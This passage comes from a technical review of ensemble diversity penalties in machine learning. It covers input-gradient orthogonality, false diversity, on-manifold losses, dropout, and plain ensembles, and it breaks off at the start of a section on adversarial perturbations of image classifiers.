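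Weight decay selected the pair that divides the features in the earlier example, but it can't do so here. When two vectors u and v are orthogonal,

‖u‖² + ‖v‖² = ‖u + v‖².

The divided pair, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the false pair both add up to (1, 1, 0) and have a total squared length of 2. Infinitely many pairs between them have the same total squared length. A single unused input is enough to make weight decay penalise real and false diversity equally.

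Members can also put large weights on separate unused inputs. The gradients (½, ½, K, 0) and (½, ½, 0, K) have a cosine of ½/(½ + K²), which is 0.005 when K = 10. *Learning Qualitatively Diverse and Interpretable Rules for Classification* shows this in convolutional networks trained on MNIST, where the networks' gradients became extremely large at pixels that never changed. The dot product of these two gradients stays at ½ for any K. But the dot product is more vulnerable to the original pair, for which it falls without limit as K grows and reaches −99.5 at K = 10.

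The sign of this failure is a large gradient on inputs that hardly vary. In tabular data, it helps to delete constant columns and standardise the rest. If a column has a standard deviation of 0.01, a weight of 0.71 on it moves the prediction by only about 0.007. After standardising, the same weight moves the prediction by about 0.71, which the prediction loss will penalise. Standardising does not help with *combinations* of inputs that hardly vary, such as the difference between two neighbouring pixels.

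For the 2022 collages, Teney and colleagues replaced nearly black pixels with random values between 0 and 0.05. This faint noise changes a prediction by about 0.01 when K is 0.71 and by about 1.4 when K is 100, so it discourages only the most extreme weights.

Multiplying each gradient entry by its input's value, as Teney and colleagues did for photographs in 2021, closes the loophole for inputs that are always zero. The third entry becomes K × 0, so the two vectors become identical and the penalty detects the duplication. An input fixed at 1 would still leave the loophole open. Centring the inputs makes every constant input zero, but then any feature close to its average also contributes almost nothing to the comparison.

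### Split pixels, failed members and cancelling errors

Neighbouring pixels carry nearly the same information, so ensemble members can use different pixels but still rely on the same feature. Suppose the four pixels of a patch all have brightness b. Member A averages pixels 1 and 3, and member B averages pixels 2 and 4. Their gradients, (½, 0, ½, 0) and (0, ½, 0, ½), are orthogonal, but both members compute b. Averaging their outputs reduces the effect of independent pixel noise, but both members fail if the patch becomes misleading. Randomising one pixel at a time affects only one member, which makes the two look different, but randomising the whole patch affects both and shows that they rely on the same feature.

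False diversity seems to arise easily on images. In the 2022 collage experiments, networks trained with only the squared-cosine penalty each relied on one or a few pixels, and it took far more than 32 networks to get one that used a feature outside the digit.

A member can also reduce the penalty by giving the same output for every input. Its gradient is then zero, and the small constant in the denominator makes its computed squared cosine zero as well. Ross and colleagues found that pressure for diversity could make a member fail when they trained pairs of networks with negative correlation learning. At low λ the two networks learned identical boundaries, and at a λ of 2 or more one of them fell to random guessing. To get two accurate but different networks, they had to search between 1 and 2 for the highest λ that left both at least 90% accurate on the training data.

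Training that scores only the average output, like negative correlation learning at λ = 1, lets members' errors cancel. If the target is 1 and two members output 6 and −4, their average is correct and they look very diverse, but removing either one ruins the prediction. Jeffares and colleagues called this learner collusion in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (2023). They found that training on the loss of the average inflates apparent diversity, and that this diversity does not carry over to new data.

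The members can still train at the same time if each has its own prediction loss, as in local independence training. This stops their errors from cancelling on the training data, but the errors can still cancel on inputs unlike any in the training data, as with the weights K and −K in the unused-input example. The sign of collusion is that the ensemble is much more accurate than its members on ordinary data and gets much worse when one member is removed.

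### Keeping gradients on the data manifold

Unused inputs and split pixels create false diversity because the penalty also counts directions that leave the data manifold, the small part of the input space that real inputs occupy.

One remedy is to compress the inputs first. *Learning Qualitatively Diverse and Interpretable Rules for Classification* does this with an autoencoder, a network that reduces each input to a short list of numbers and reconstructs the input from them. Its images showed simple shapes that varied in type, size, rotation and position. In the labelled images, the size, horizontal position and vertical position were either all above their medians or all below, so any one of the three was enough to predict the label. The autoencoder also trained on images with other combinations of the three.

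A classifier trained normally on the compressed images used all three factors. With the penalty, two of the three members used the horizontal and vertical positions almost exclusively. The third used mainly size, with less success because the compressed representation mixed size with position. It also lost some accuracy on the training data, so real diversity can lower a member's training accuracy, but a member with accuracy near chance has failed to learn the task.

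Teney and colleagues proposed a different remedy in 2022. They keep the original inputs but penalise the part of each gradient that points off the manifold. Averaged over the training examples, the loss is

L = (1/M) Σₘ ℓₘ + (λ₁/M²) Σ_{m,l} cos²(∇fₘ, ∇f_l) + (λ₂/M) Σₘ ‖P(∇fₘ) − ∇fₘ‖².

Here ℓₘ is the prediction loss of member m, and P projects a gradient onto an estimate of the manifold. The simplest estimate uses PCA and keeps only the directions in which the data vary most. In the unused-input example, the projection removes the third entry, so the last term penalises each member by K², which pushes K towards zero.

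PCA can only represent a flat manifold. For a curved one, Teney and colleagues use a variational autoencoder (VAE), an autoencoder that adds randomness to its compressed representation during training. They pass the gradient through a linearised copy of the VAE to calculate how the reconstruction would change if the input moved slightly along the gradient. If the VAE reconstructs only realistic images, a move towards an unrealistic one leaves the reconstruction almost unchanged, so the projection removes that part of the gradient.

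An optional fine-tuning stage then switches off both penalties. For each pixel of each image, only the member with the largest gradient there receives the original value, and the other members receive a random one. This lets the members improve their accuracy without converging on the same feature.

The table shows results on the four-block collages. Each figure is the best member's accuracy averaged over four test sets. In each set, only one block still predicts the label. A classifier that uses the digit perfectly and ignores the other blocks scores 62.5%, because it is right every time on one test set and half the time on the other three.

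| Training | Members | Average best-member accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8 | 62.5% |
| Squared cosine | 8 | 63.0% |
| Squared cosine | 1,024 | 71.9% |
| Dot product | 8 | 64.2% |
| Dot product | 128 | 79.2% |
| Squared cosine and on-manifold loss, PCA | 8 | 72.3% |
| Squared cosine and on-manifold loss, VAE | 8 | 76.2% |
| The same with a VAE, then fine-tuned | 8 | 84.8% |
| Networks trained with one informative block each | – | 85.5% |

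The on-manifold loss greatly reduces the number of members needed, but the comparison is somewhat biased in its favour. The manifold estimate used both the training and test images, so it included every combination of blocks, which the other methods were not given. Before fine-tuning, the new method also scored lower than 128 members trained with the dot product. Eight members trained with the dot product averaged 73.7% in the 2021 paper, compared with 64.2% here. The two papers used different images and networks, so results on these collages are sensitive to such details.

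Camelyon17 is a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, and the task is to detect tumours at hospitals absent from the training data. Teney and colleagues trained 12 linear classifiers on frozen image features. They also tried projecting the gradients before comparing them, a stricter method that had failed in early tests with neural networks. With the most favourable of ten feature extractors, the best classifier reached 68.4% with no penalty, 74.6% with the squared-cosine penalty, and 81.6% with both the penalty and projection. Averaged over all ten extractors, the penalty added 2.6 percentage points, and the penalty with projection added 6.0. For one extractor the gain was only 0.1 points. All these results depend on someone being able to identify the best classifier.

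The results were weaker on GQA, a dataset of questions about photographs. For yes/no questions, three members trained with both penalties raised the best accuracy on uncommon answers from 66.5% to 72.5%, while the squared cosine alone reached 67.1%. On the full dataset, the baseline scored 35.6% on uncommon answers, and two versions of the method did no better, at 35.2% and 33.8%. The members again relied on different regions of the images, so using different evidence does not guarantee that any of it will be more reliable.

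The remedy also depends on what the manifold data contain. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are equal in the unlabelled data as well as the training data, so the manifold is the line x₁ = x₂. Projecting a gradient (w₁, w₂) onto this line gives

((w₁ + w₂)/2, (w₁ + w₂)/2).

An accurate member's weights sum to 1, so its projected gradient is always (½, ½). A member that uses only x₁ therefore has the same projected gradient as one that uses only x₂. The gentler on-manifold loss is ½ for each of these members and 0 for a member with weights (½, ½), so it discourages the separation that the ensemble needs.

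The unlabelled data must therefore contain enough inputs that break the correlation for the manifold estimate to include the direction in which the features differ. If x₁ and x₂ each take the values +1 and −1 equally often and differ on 5% of inputs, the direction (1, 1) accounts for 95% of the variance. Keeping only enough PCA directions to explain 85% of the variance, as Teney and colleagues did for the collages, would discard the only direction that distinguishes the features. Someone who suspects that two features rarely conflict can keep more directions or add examples of the conflict.

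### Independent factors without orthogonal gradients

The penalty can make the opposite mistake and punish members that use different factors. Xu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Directions Orthogonal to a Classifier*, show this with factors that are independent once the label is known. In a simple version of their construction, the label y is +1 or −1, and the factors z₁ and z₂ are each y plus independent normal noise of variance 1. The recorded inputs are

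x₁ = z₁ − z₂ and x₂ = z₂.

A classifier that uses z₁ has to compute x₁ + x₂, so its gradient points along (1, 1). A classifier that uses z₂ has a gradient along (0, 1). The cosine between these gradients is 0.71, and the squared cosine is ½, even though the classifiers use different factors. If the classifier for z₁ stays fixed and the penalty is strong, the second member's gradient moves to the direction (−1, 1). That member then computes 2z₂ − z₁, which mixes the two factors, and it is right only 67% of the time, compared with 84% for z₂ alone.

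Xu and colleagues also prove that the penalty can prefer a redundant member. Their numerical example has five inputs, and its printed matrix has to be transposed for the arithmetic to work. Three classifiers then have scores proportional to

A = 2x₁ + 5x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅,

B = x₄ + x₅,

C = −x₁ + x₄ + x₅.

A adds up three hidden quantities, C adds up two of the same three, and B uses two different ones. B and C are equally accurate. The cosine between A and B is 0.25, and between A and C it is exactly 0. The penalty is therefore lower when A is paired with C than with B, even though only B adds new evidence.

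The failure comes from how the recorded inputs mix the factors. In the simple example, small random changes to x₂ affect both z₁ and z₂, so the two classifiers respond together. *Learning Qualitatively Diverse and Interpretable Rules for Classification* argues that local independence should still recover the factors if the representation distorts them but preserves angles, but this mixing does not preserve angles.

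Xu and colleagues offer an alternative that needs no gradients. When the labels are equally common, they take the log-odds of a classifier that uses all the evidence and subtract those of a classifier that uses only the known factor. In the example, the full log-odds are 2z₁ + 2z₂, and subtracting 2z₁ leaves 2z₂. The full classifier must use all the evidence, which simplicity bias can prevent, so Xu and colleagues suggest training it with diversity penalties. The method also requires the classes to overlap, so it can't be used when a feature determines the label perfectly.

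### Checks after training

No value of the penalty can rule out these failures, so a practitioner has to test the members directly. In the table, x₁ and x₂ both equal the label in training, and n is an irrelevant input drawn from a standard normal distribution. Where a cell has two figures, they are for members A and B. The last column shows how often the members disagree on inputs where x₁ and x₂ point to different labels.

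| Members | Squared cosine | Accuracy | Accuracy with x₁ randomised | Disagreement when x₁ and x₂ conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A uses x₁, B uses x₂ | 0 | 100%, 100% | 50%, 100% | 100% |
| Both use mostly x₁, with opposite weights on an unused input | 0 | 100%, 100% | 50%, 50% | 0% |
| Each uses alternate pixels of x₁ | 0 | 100%, 100% | 50%, 50% | 0% |
| A uses x₁, B is constant | 0 | 100%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 50% |
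| A computes x₁ + n, B computes x₁ − n | 0 | 84%, 84% | 50%, 50% | 32% |

Member accuracy takes the least effort to check and should come first. Practitioners should record it separately for each member on training and validation data, because an accurate ensemble prediction can hide a failed member or errors that cancel out.

Per-feature randomisation is the most informative check. In the table, only the pair that really divides the features has a member that stays accurate when x₁ is randomised. The test should randomise whole groups of inputs that carry the same information, such as an image region or all the columns derived from one measurement. The test is also worth repeating on the averaged ensemble, which can still depend mainly on one feature, and on an ensemble of the same size trained without the penalty, to show how much difference random seeds make alone.

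Measuring disagreement on shifted data requires no labels, so it can be used when nobody can name the features in advance. It should come after the accuracy check, because a failed member also disagrees with the others. Disagreement on ordinary test data is a poor substitute. On a dataset of mushroom measurements, Ross and colleagues trained members with an average squared cosine similarity of zero between their gradients, but the members' errors still had a correlation of 0.9 on a random test split. When they trained on the half of the examples nearest the centre of the data and tested on the rest, the correlation was 0.3, compared with 0.9 for a plain ensemble.

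## Comparison with dropout, weight decay and plain ensembles

A diversity penalty may be unnecessary even when it makes ensemble members rely on different features, because weight decay, dropout and plain ensembles can also bring more features into use and need less computation. How well they do this depends on why a network neglects a feature, for example because the feature is small in scale or hard to learn.

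### Features that differ only in scale

Suppose the target is z and the two features are x₁ = 3z and x₂ = z. A linear model fits perfectly whenever 3w₁ + w₂ = 1. Weight decay gives the solution with the smallest w₁² + w₂², which is (0.3, 0.1). The first feature contributes 0.9z and the second 0.1z, so 90% of the output comes from the larger feature. Weight decay favours the larger feature because that feature needs less weight to make the same contribution. If one feature is s times as large as the other, its share of the output is s²/(1 + s²), which is 99% when s = 10.

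A plain ensemble of linear models does no better. Without weight decay, gradient descent moves the weights only along the direction (3, 1), so each member keeps the part of its random starting weights perpendicular to that direction. Over many members those parts average out, so the ensemble's average weights are again (0.3, 0.1).

The squared-cosine penalty also leaves the combined model unchanged. With a strong penalty and a little weight decay, two members settle at (0.4, −0.2) and (0.2, 0.4), which are orthogonal and both fit the data. Their average is (0.3, 0.1), the same model that weight decay gives without the penalty. Standardising the inputs fixes the problem in all three cases, because the features are then the same size and their average shares are equal.

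Input dropout divides the output evenly even without standardising. At each training step it sets each input to zero with probability p and divides the surviving inputs by 1 − p, which keeps every contribution the same on average. Let the two inputs contribute c₁z and c₂z, and let z have variance 1. Each contribution now varies randomly, with a variance of q times its square, where q = p/(1 − p). The expected squared error is therefore

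(1 − c₁ − c₂)² + q(c₁² + c₂²).

The second term has the same form as the output penalty in neural additive models. It depends on the contributions and not on the weights, so the scale of an input doesn't matter. Setting both derivatives to zero gives

c₁ = c₂ = 1/(2 + q).

At p = 0.1, each input contributes 0.47, so the prediction is about 5% too small. At p = 0.5, each contributes 0.33, so the prediction is a third too small. This shrinkage matters for a numerical target but doesn't change the sign of a classifier's score.

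Equal shares reduce the error when an input fails. If noise of the same variance replaces one of the two inputs, chosen at random, the average squared error is 0.82 for the weight-decay solution and 0.50 for dropout at p = 0.1.

### Features that are harder to learn

Now suppose that x₁ equals the label, +1 or −1, and that the product x₂x₃ also equals the label, although neither x₂ nor x₃ predicts it alone. The product is an interaction, and a network has to learn to combine the two inputs before it can use it. Dropout destroys the product whenever either input is missing. If the model adds a contribution from x₁ to one from a product of k inputs, the same calculation gives each contribution a size proportional to 1/q_k, where

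q_k = 1/(1 − p)ᵏ − 1.

At p = 0.5, q₁ is 1 and q₂ is 3, so x₁ gets 75% of the output and the product gets 25%. A product of four inputs would get 6%. Dropout thus divides reliance evenly between features of different sizes but gives more of it to simple features than to complex ones.

Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2021), in *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects*, prove a general version of this. Without the rescaling, input dropout at rate p shrinks a product of k inputs to (1 − p)ᵏ of its size on average, and more training data doesn't remove the bias. Dropout also slows the learning of interactions. In their tests, weight decay and early stopping didn't specifically suppress interactions in this way.

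The best dropout rate depends on the features the task needs. Lengerich and colleagues added k random inputs to a dataset of newsgroup posts, along with a new class that was the correct label whenever all k inputs exceeded 0.5. The best rate fell from 0.375 with one added input to 0.25 with two and 0.125 with three. On bicycle hire records, where demand depends on combinations of features such as hour and day, the best rate was zero.

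The 75–25 division assumes that the model always adds the same two contributions. A flexible network could learn to detect when x₁ is missing and use the product instead, which is why one might try high dropout rates. This works poorly on images when dropout removes single pixels. Suppose any one of ten pixels is enough to recognise a digit, while recognising a feature of a photograph takes ten pixels together. At a rate of 0.5, dropout hides the digit and leaves the photograph's feature intact in about one in a million training images. Removing whole regions would produce far more examples of this kind, but someone would have to know which regions to remove.

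### Why a plain ensemble can use more features than one network

Plain ensembles often improve accuracy even though their members differ only in random seed. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, explain this by assuming that images have several "views", features that are each enough to identify the class. A car might be recognisable by its wheels, windows or headlights, though a photograph from the front may not show the wheels.

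In their simplest example, each of two classes has two features. Both features appear at full strength in 80% of images, only the first in 10%, and only the second in 10%. Each image also carries a faint trace of one feature from the other class. A network quickly learns one feature per class, which is enough to classify 90% of the training images correctly. Those images then contribute almost nothing to the gradient, and the remaining 10% are too few for the network to learn the missing features. The network instead memorises those few images from incidental noise, so it reaches 100% training accuracy but only 90% accuracy on new images.

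Which feature a network learns depends on its random starting weights, and each feature is equally likely. The chance that ten members all learn the same feature for a given class is 1 in 512. When an image shows only one feature, the members that learned it give a strong score and the rest respond weakly to the faint trace of the other class, so the average is usually right. Allen-Zhu and Li prove a version of this for two-layer convolutional networks, where averaging cuts the error to about a fiftieth of a single network's.

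Their experiments support the account. On CIFAR-100, ten networks of the same standard design averaged 71.7% accuracy separately and reached 76.9% as an ensemble. Training the sum of the ten as one large network gave only 68.9%, so the ensemble's gain did not come from size. In another test, they fed new networks the output of an intermediate layer of a fixed pretrained network, but gave each only an eighth of the channels. For one design, this reduced the accuracy of single networks from 78.5% to 74.9%, but that of the ensemble only from 81.8% to 81.7%.

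The theory treats a class's features as equally easy to learn, so chance decides which ones a network learns. If one feature is much simpler, every seed leads to it, and the theory predicts that a plain ensemble will fail. This fits the results of Shah and colleagues, whose plain ensembles helped when the features were equally complex but not when one was simple. Ensembles also gave no clear improvement on artificial inputs drawn from normal distributions, which lack separate views, even though the members varied more in accuracy than those trained on CIFAR-100.

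Knowledge distillation can transfer much of the ensemble's benefit to one network by training it to match the ensemble's probabilities instead of the labels. Because the ensemble responds to faint traces of every feature, the new network has to learn features that it would not have learned from the labels alone. In the CIFAR-100 test, distillation raised a single network's accuracy from 71.7% to 73.7%. Distillation is a useful alternative to a diversity penalty when only one network can be deployed, but it can't pass on a feature that no ensemble member has learned.

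### The four-block collages

The collages of Teney and colleagues test the case in which plain ensembles should fail. Each image has four blocks: an MNIST digit, a house number from SVHN, a piece of clothing from Fashion-MNIST and a photograph from CIFAR-10. Images in one class show a handwritten 0, a house number 0, a pullover and a car, and images in the other show a handwritten 1, a house number 1, a coat and a truck. All images are grey, and each dataset's block is always in the same position.

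The blocks agree perfectly in the 51,200 training collages. As in the earlier version, only one block is informative in each of the four test sets, so a network that ignores that block should score about 50%. The classifiers had two hidden layers of 16 units and were trained for a fixed number of steps. Each figure in the table is the highest accuracy any member reached on a given test set, averaged over five runs.

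| Training | MNIST | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 random seeds | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 32 members with dropout | 98.7% | 54.8% | 52.9% | 54.9% |
| 32 members with a penalty on gradient size (L1) | 98.9% | 49.8% | 50.7% | 49.9% |
| 8 members with the dot-product penalty | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| 32 members with the dot-product penalty | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
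| 96 members with the dot-product penalty | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |
| Trained with only that block informative | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

Teney and colleagues conclude that every unpenalised network used only the digit. But dropout seems to have had a small effect, since a score near 55% on 10,240 test images is hard to attribute to chance. Teney and colleagues applied dropout to single pixels and found by tuning that a rate of 0.5 worked best, but they report that even very high rates did not force the networks to use other parts of the image. They did not remove whole blocks, so the experiment does not show how a stronger form of dropout would perform.

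The penalty is much better than any of these alternatives at getting members to use the harder blocks. But the four figures in each row usually come from four different members. In a breakdown for 32 members, the member that did best on house numbers scored 79.3% on them but only 51.0% on handwritten digits, 52.2% on clothing and 51.4% on photographs. It averaged 58.5% over the four test sets, while the best-member figures average about 77%. No single member reaches that 77%, and the figures don't measure how well an average of all 32 would do. They show that the collection contains useful alternatives if a practitioner can find the right one.

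### Photographs with new backgrounds and styles

The advantage is smaller on real photographs, and other penalties match much of it. In Biased Activity Recognition (BAR), models classify photographs into six activities. The training photographs show each activity in a typical place, such as climbing on rock, while the test photographs show it elsewhere, such as climbing on ice. PACS has seven object classes in four styles, and models are usually trained on three styles and tested on the fourth.

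For both datasets, Teney and colleagues trained 64 small classifiers on features from a fixed network. They also tried two penalties that apply to each classifier separately, one on the length of its input gradients and one on the size of its logits, the raw scores before conversion to probabilities. The table gives accuracy in percent, with art as the unseen style for PACS.

| Training | BAR: average member | BAR: ensemble | BAR: best member | PACS: average member | PACS: ensemble | PACS: best member |
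|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random seeds only | 62.0 | 63.1 | 64.9 | 84.48 | 84.62 | 85.71 |
| Gradient-length penalty | 63.7 | 64.5 | 67.0 | 85.12 | 85.06 | 85.84 |
| Logit penalty | 64.3 | 65.2 | 67.0 | 84.46 | 84.81 | 85.16 |
| Dot-product penalty | 64.4 | 66.1 | 67.1 | 85.14 | 84.62 | 86.80 |

On BAR, the dot-product penalty raised the ensemble's accuracy by 3.0 percentage points, but 2.4 of those points came from an increase in the members' average accuracy. Averaging the members' predictions added 1.7 points to that average with the penalty and 1.1 without it, so greater diversity accounts for perhaps 0.6 points. The logit penalty, which doesn't compare members, raised the ensemble's accuracy by 2.1 points. The best member was almost equally accurate under all three penalties.

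Teney and colleagues chose the strength of every regulariser on BAR by its accuracy on the shifted test set, because they found no other reliable way. The comparison between regularisers is therefore reasonably fair, but it is less fair to the random-seed baseline, which had no penalty strength to tune. All the BAR gains are probably larger than a practitioner without labelled test data could expect.

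On PACS with art as the unseen style, the ensemble's accuracy was 84.62% both with and without the penalty, while the best member improved by about one point. Over all four styles, the penalty raised the average member from 82.0% to 82.9%, the ensemble from 82.0% to 82.5%, and the best member from 82.9% to 84.2%. With the penalty, the ensemble was therefore slightly less accurate than its average member.

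In the PACS tests, Teney and colleagues also used the test images to decide when to stop training the underlying feature network, choosing the point where its accuracy on the test style was highest. They developed the method mostly on the collages and on PACS with art as the unseen style, where earlier methods had shown the clearest improvements. The results for art may therefore overstate the method's benefit more than those for the other styles.

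Teney and colleagues defend best-member accuracy as the limit of what any selection method could achieve. They argue that publication already selects for methods that happen to do well on the test set, and that choosing a member is at least explicit. Their strongest evidence is the transfer test described earlier, from art images to another photograph collection. In that test, the dot-product penalty's AUC of 79.7 also beat the 76.3 of the best rival, a penalty on the L1 size of the gradients. So the choice made on art images carried over to other images, though the test covered only two classes.

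### Tables of measurements and hospital records

Local independence training is easier to compare fairly because Ross and colleagues tested the averaged ensemble directly. They used five public datasets and two kinds of split. A random split draws training and test examples from the same distribution. An extrapolation split trains on the half of the examples closest to the centre of the data and tests on the rest. The table gives the AUC, averaged over ten runs.

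| Dataset | Random split: plain | Random split: local independence | Extrapolation: plain | Extrapolation: negative correlation | Extrapolation: local independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Ionosphere | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Sonar | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| SPECTF | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Electricity | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

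The gain under extrapolation is large only on the mushroom and ionosphere data. The differences on sonar and SPECTF (heart-scan measurements) are within the variation between runs, and the gain on electricity is only 0.01. Bagging, which trains each member on a random resample of the examples, performed much like the plain ensemble. Every method could be tuned on shifted validation examples, but the penalised methods had more settings to choose from.

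The hospital study used records of about 1.05 million patient visits to predict death in hospital. With the full training data, local independence training and random restarts (the paper's name for a plain ensemble) both had an AUC of 0.750. Negative correlation learning was slightly higher, at 0.753. The weakest diversity penalty tested was consistently selected in validation, which suggests that the data allowed few models that were both different and equally good.

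The result changed when the training set had only 1,000 cases. Local independence training reached 0.711, compared with 0.697 for negative correlation learning, 0.690 for bagging and 0.684 for restarts. Its gain over restarts is large compared with the variation of about 0.001 between runs. Many different models can fit a small training set, and Ross and colleagues suggest that ordinary ensemble members tend to make similar guesses where the data don't determine the answer.

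The most commonly selected ensemble size was 13 for local independence training and 8 for restarts. This difference matters less because restarts could also have used 13 members but usually validated better with fewer. Ross and colleagues also found similar improvements with two strongly penalised members and 13 weakly penalised ones, so the gain did not depend on having many members. Local independence training took about 1.5 times as long as restarts.

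All the real-data runs used dropout and weight decay, whether or not they also used the diversity penalty. They therefore show what local independence adds to those methods, but not whether it could replace them. Ross and colleagues do not report results without dropout, so dropout's own effect on the hospital task is unknown.

### When forced diversity lowers accuracy

For large image classifiers, pushing members' predictions apart usually makes the ensemble worse. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, trained 574 ensembles with four regularisers that could either encourage or discourage such differences. They used the identity

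ensemble loss = average member loss − diversity,

where diversity is the amount by which averaging the predictions reduces the loss. Greater diversity improves the ensemble only if the average member's loss increases by less.

Encouraging diversity improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks. It worsened 61% of 134 ensembles of large networks and made no significant difference to another 29%. On ImageNet, an ensemble of three networks scored 71.5% with ordinary training, 71.1% with moderate encouragement and 70.2% with strong encouragement. Discouraging diversity left accuracy similar or better in 74% of 149 ensembles of large networks. The pattern also held under a mild distribution shift, a new set of images for the CIFAR-10 task.

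Abe and colleagues attribute the difference to how often large networks are both correct and confident. Suppose four members each give the correct class a probability of 0.99, so that the ensemble's loss, −log 0.99, is 0.01. If diversity training lowers one of these probabilities to 0.60, diversity rises by about 0.02, but the average member loss rises by about 0.13 and the ensemble's loss goes up to 0.11. Making members differ when their predictions are already correct therefore raises the loss. Small networks make more mistakes, and disagreement can correct some of them. Large ensembles did benefit from diversity in regression, where one member can overshoot while another undershoots.

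A diversity regulariser would avoid this drawback if it changed only the predictions that would otherwise be wrong. In practice, it increased disagreement mostly on images that an ordinary ensemble already classified correctly. The same was true of small networks, but they made more errors that disagreement could help correct.

Abe and colleagues also compared more than 1,000 ensembles drawn from a pool of independently trained networks. When member accuracy was equal, ensembles that mixed different designs did slightly better. But the best ensembles consisted of the most accurate networks, even though these networks made nearly the same predictions. A practitioner with spare computation may therefore gain more by making the members more accurate than by making them more varied.

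These experiments do not test gradient penalties, which allow members to agree fully on correct training predictions. The accompanying literature review lists local independence training, which uses such a penalty, among methods with no consistently demonstrated benefit outside small networks. The results here fit that assessment fairly well. Ross and colleagues used networks with one hidden layer on tabular data, and the squared-cosine penalty hardly improved on a plain ensemble in the CIFAR-100 tests in *First-order Repulsive Deep Ensembles*.

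Rubinstein and colleagues found that training ensemble members to disagree gave a large gain in accuracy on shifted data, even with a large pretrained network. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions of ImageNet classes, their 50-member ensemble reached 53.8%, compared with 48.5% for independent members with varied training settings. Both ensembles had the same number of members and trainable layers. The conflict with Abe and colleagues may be smaller than it appears, because this method encourages disagreement mostly on difficult examples, where members have less accuracy to lose. The gains were also on images unlike the training data, and accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images did not improve.

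In their independent re-test of DivDis and D-BAT, described earlier, Benoit and colleagues found that changing the unlabelled data could undo a method's advantage. A method's success on the benchmark its developers designed it for is therefore weak evidence that it will do well on a new dataset.

Recent work has not overturned these findings. Of the 2026 studies described earlier, *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* found that larger member losses cancelled out the added disagreement, much as Abe and colleagues would predict, and Yunis found no added variety in larger image classifiers. Neither study tested a penalty on aligned input gradients, so that penalty still lacks a convincing large-scale test.

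Dropout can also act on whole ensemble members instead of input features. In *Regularized Neural Ensemblers*, Pineda Arango, Janowski and colleagues (2024) train a network to combine the predictions of existing models and randomly remove some of those models at each step. Without this dropout, the combining network could put all its weight on the model that does best on the validation data. For uncorrelated, standardised predictions, they prove that diversity falls no lower than the dropout rate as the best model's predictions approach perfect correlation with the target.

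Compared with a simple method that adds models one at a time whenever they improve validation results, one version of the combining network had a lower loss on four of seven groups of tasks and a higher loss on the other three. The combining network can spread weight among models that already differ, but it can't make any of them learn a neglected feature.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

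Local independence training and the plain ensemble should be compared using the same amount of computation. Since local independence training takes about 1.5 times as long, 13 penalised members should be compared with about 20 plain ones, or with 13 larger plain ones. Searching for good settings also takes computation. Ross and colleagues tested 80 combinations of penalty strength and ensemble size for local independence training, but only the five sizes for plain ensembles. A fairer search would use the other 75 trials to tune the plain ensemble's dropout rate, weight decay and learning rate. If only one network will be deployed, the comparison should also include a network distilled from the plain ensemble.

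Comparisons also need to control for the number of members, because the best of many members looks good partly by luck. If the accuracies of 64 members are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best will be about 1.2 points above the average. If a penalty doubles the standard deviation without improving the average, the best will be about 2.3 points above it. Extra variation can therefore raise best-member accuracy even when most members are no better. Comparing the best of 64 penalised members with a single ordinary network would be even more misleading.

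Researchers should tune every method on the same data, none of it from the final test set. If they have labelled examples from the deployment setting, they should use them to tune the plain ensemble too. If they don't, they should tune every method on validation data that resemble the training data, even though this often favours a weak diversity penalty or none. Running the comparison with and without the deployment examples would show how much of a reported gain depends on having them.

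The methods compared must also use the same selection rule. An averaged ensemble should be compared with another averaged ensemble, and a member chosen with 100 labelled examples should be compared with a plain member chosen with the same 100. Best-member accuracy on the test set can be reported alongside these figures as an upper bound. On PACS art images, the penalised best member scores 2.2 points higher than the plain ensemble but only 1.1 points higher than the plain best member, and the penalised ensemble shows no gain over the plain one.

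## Robustness to adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier give the wrong label. An ensemble that copes well with natural shifts, such as new backgrounds or new hospitals, can still fail under attack, because an attacker looks for the most harmful change available.

Small changes do damage because their effects add up across features. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose a linear classifier gives each number a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. Moving every number by 0.01 in the harmful direction, which hardly anyone would notice in the image, lowers the log-odds of the correct label by 3,072 × 0.1 × 0.01, or about 3.1. That can take the label's probability from 0.82 to 0.17.

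The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of a neural network's prediction loss with respect to the input, then moves every feature by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and keeps every feature within ε of its original value. PGD is usually the harder test, because a network's gradient changes as the input moves.

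A white-box attacker knows the model's weights and can compute its gradients. Without this access, a black-box attacker typically trains a substitute model, called a surrogate, and attacks that instead. This works because a perturbation made for one model often fools another, a property called transferability. *TRS* (2021), which analyses transfer mathematically, counts a perturbation as transferring only if both models classify the original input correctly and the perturbed input wrongly.

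### What different gradients can protect against

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) makes the case for diversity as a defence. If two members' loss gradients point the same way, a perturbation that raises one member's loss will probably raise the other's. When the gradients are misaligned, fewer directions raise both losses, so an attacker has fewer to exploit.

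Some arithmetic shows how much this could help. Let g₁, …, g_M be the input gradients of M members' scores, each of length 1 and all at right angles. The ensemble's gradient is their average, and

‖(g₁ + … + g_M)/M‖² = M/M² = 1/M,

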